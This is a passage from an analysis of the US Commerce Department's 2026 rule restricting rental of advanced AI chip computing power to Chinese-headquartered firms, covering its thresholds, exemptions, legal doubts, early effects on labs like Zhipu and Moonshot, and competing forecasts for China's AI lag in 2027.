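Renting advanced chips grew while BIS's rules on it were unclear. An October 2023 rule barred exporters from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule didn't say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had also long advised that selling computing as a service fell outside its rules. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered these rentals all along. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS applies that rule where a Chinese company is the buyer or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

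The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its terms. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That total combines the computing power of data centres that share their work, and it includes access through intermediaries. If a data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them out in this way.

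Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 215 of Nvidia's B300s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had 2.7 times as much. On 760 H100s, a lab could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years at 40% utilisation. The threshold is high enough for experiments and small models but too low for anything near the frontier. Each customer's limit may be lower in practice if BIS counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS will do this or count each customer separately.

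Data centres that already rented out more than this have 90 days to get a licence. AnJie Broad, a Chinese law firm, says they must have the licence by 17 February 2027, and that applying by then isn't enough. BIS decides case by case and hasn't said what it will consider.

Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil for any use. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but the rule on renting to Chinese companies still applies to them. Another provision tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk, so this provision may also reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips.

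The main exemption covers computing that a company uses only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as shopping sites and video apps do. It excludes systems that generate anything new. But the same chips can do both jobs, so someone has to check how the company uses them. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. McGuire said a broad reading could turn the exemption into "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

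The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill. Enforcement is also uncertain, because BIS has to enforce a rule it didn't design. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

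### The first reported effects

Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times, one of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it can't explain much of the delay so far.

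The progress of GLM-5.5, Zhipu's flagship model, will be better evidence. If losing rented Nvidia chips still delays it, the Chinese chips in Zhipu's new gigawatt-class data centre are probably either not yet a good substitute for training or needed to serve its users.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers abroad. It has abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. The person said capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference, and estimated that the company's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers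 about training on their processors.

Larger companies have more options. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Hindustan Times reports that both companies, along with ByteDance, probably hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and that the outlook for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu is much worse.

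Nvidia reacted quickly, telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in the region. This suggests data-centre owners expect BIS to enforce the rule, at least for now.

### What each view predicts for 2027

If IFP's October projection was right and the rule ended all renting, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. That is still more than it has now. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, better algorithms make up for a loss of that size in

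$$\frac{\log(8.8/6.0)}{\log 6} \approx 0.21 \text{ years}$$

or about two and a half months. At threefold a year it takes a little over four. Spread evenly over the country, the loss would be modest, but it will fall mostly on the labs that rent.

ChinaTalk instead estimates how much later China's large clusters will reach a given total of computing power. By its estimate, every 10% of rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

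People who think engineering defeats the controls would expect the lag to stay at around six or seven months. In their view, labs would move to Ascend and T-Head chips, DeepSeek's V5 would turn out well, and the rule would mainly have sent Chinese developers to Huawei sooner. Chan expects some of this over time, since labs that train on Chinese chips are less vulnerable to American rules, but he expects the lag to grow in the near term.

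If McGuire and Amodei are right, the gap should widen clearly, because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the rented ones. Chinese labs would release flagship models less often, and those without stockpiles would fall behind first. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems.

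According to Allen and IFP, the outcome depends on how BIS applies the rule. If BIS grants most licences or reads the exemption for recommendation systems broadly, little will change, and that would be a failure of enforcement rather than a success for engineering. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers a middle course more likely than either a deal with China or strict enforcement.

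A wider gap in 2027 wouldn't settle the argument by itself, because American companies are also blocking distillation. Comparing Chinese labs would help separate the two causes. Moonshot trains largely on rented chips, while DeepSeek has spent more than a year adapting its software to Huawei's, and both have had trouble with the new defences against distillation. If Moonshot falls well behind DeepSeek, the likelier reason is lost access to Nvidia chips. If both slip by about the same amount, the blocking of distillation probably mattered more, unless Huawei's chips have performed poorly for DeepSeek.
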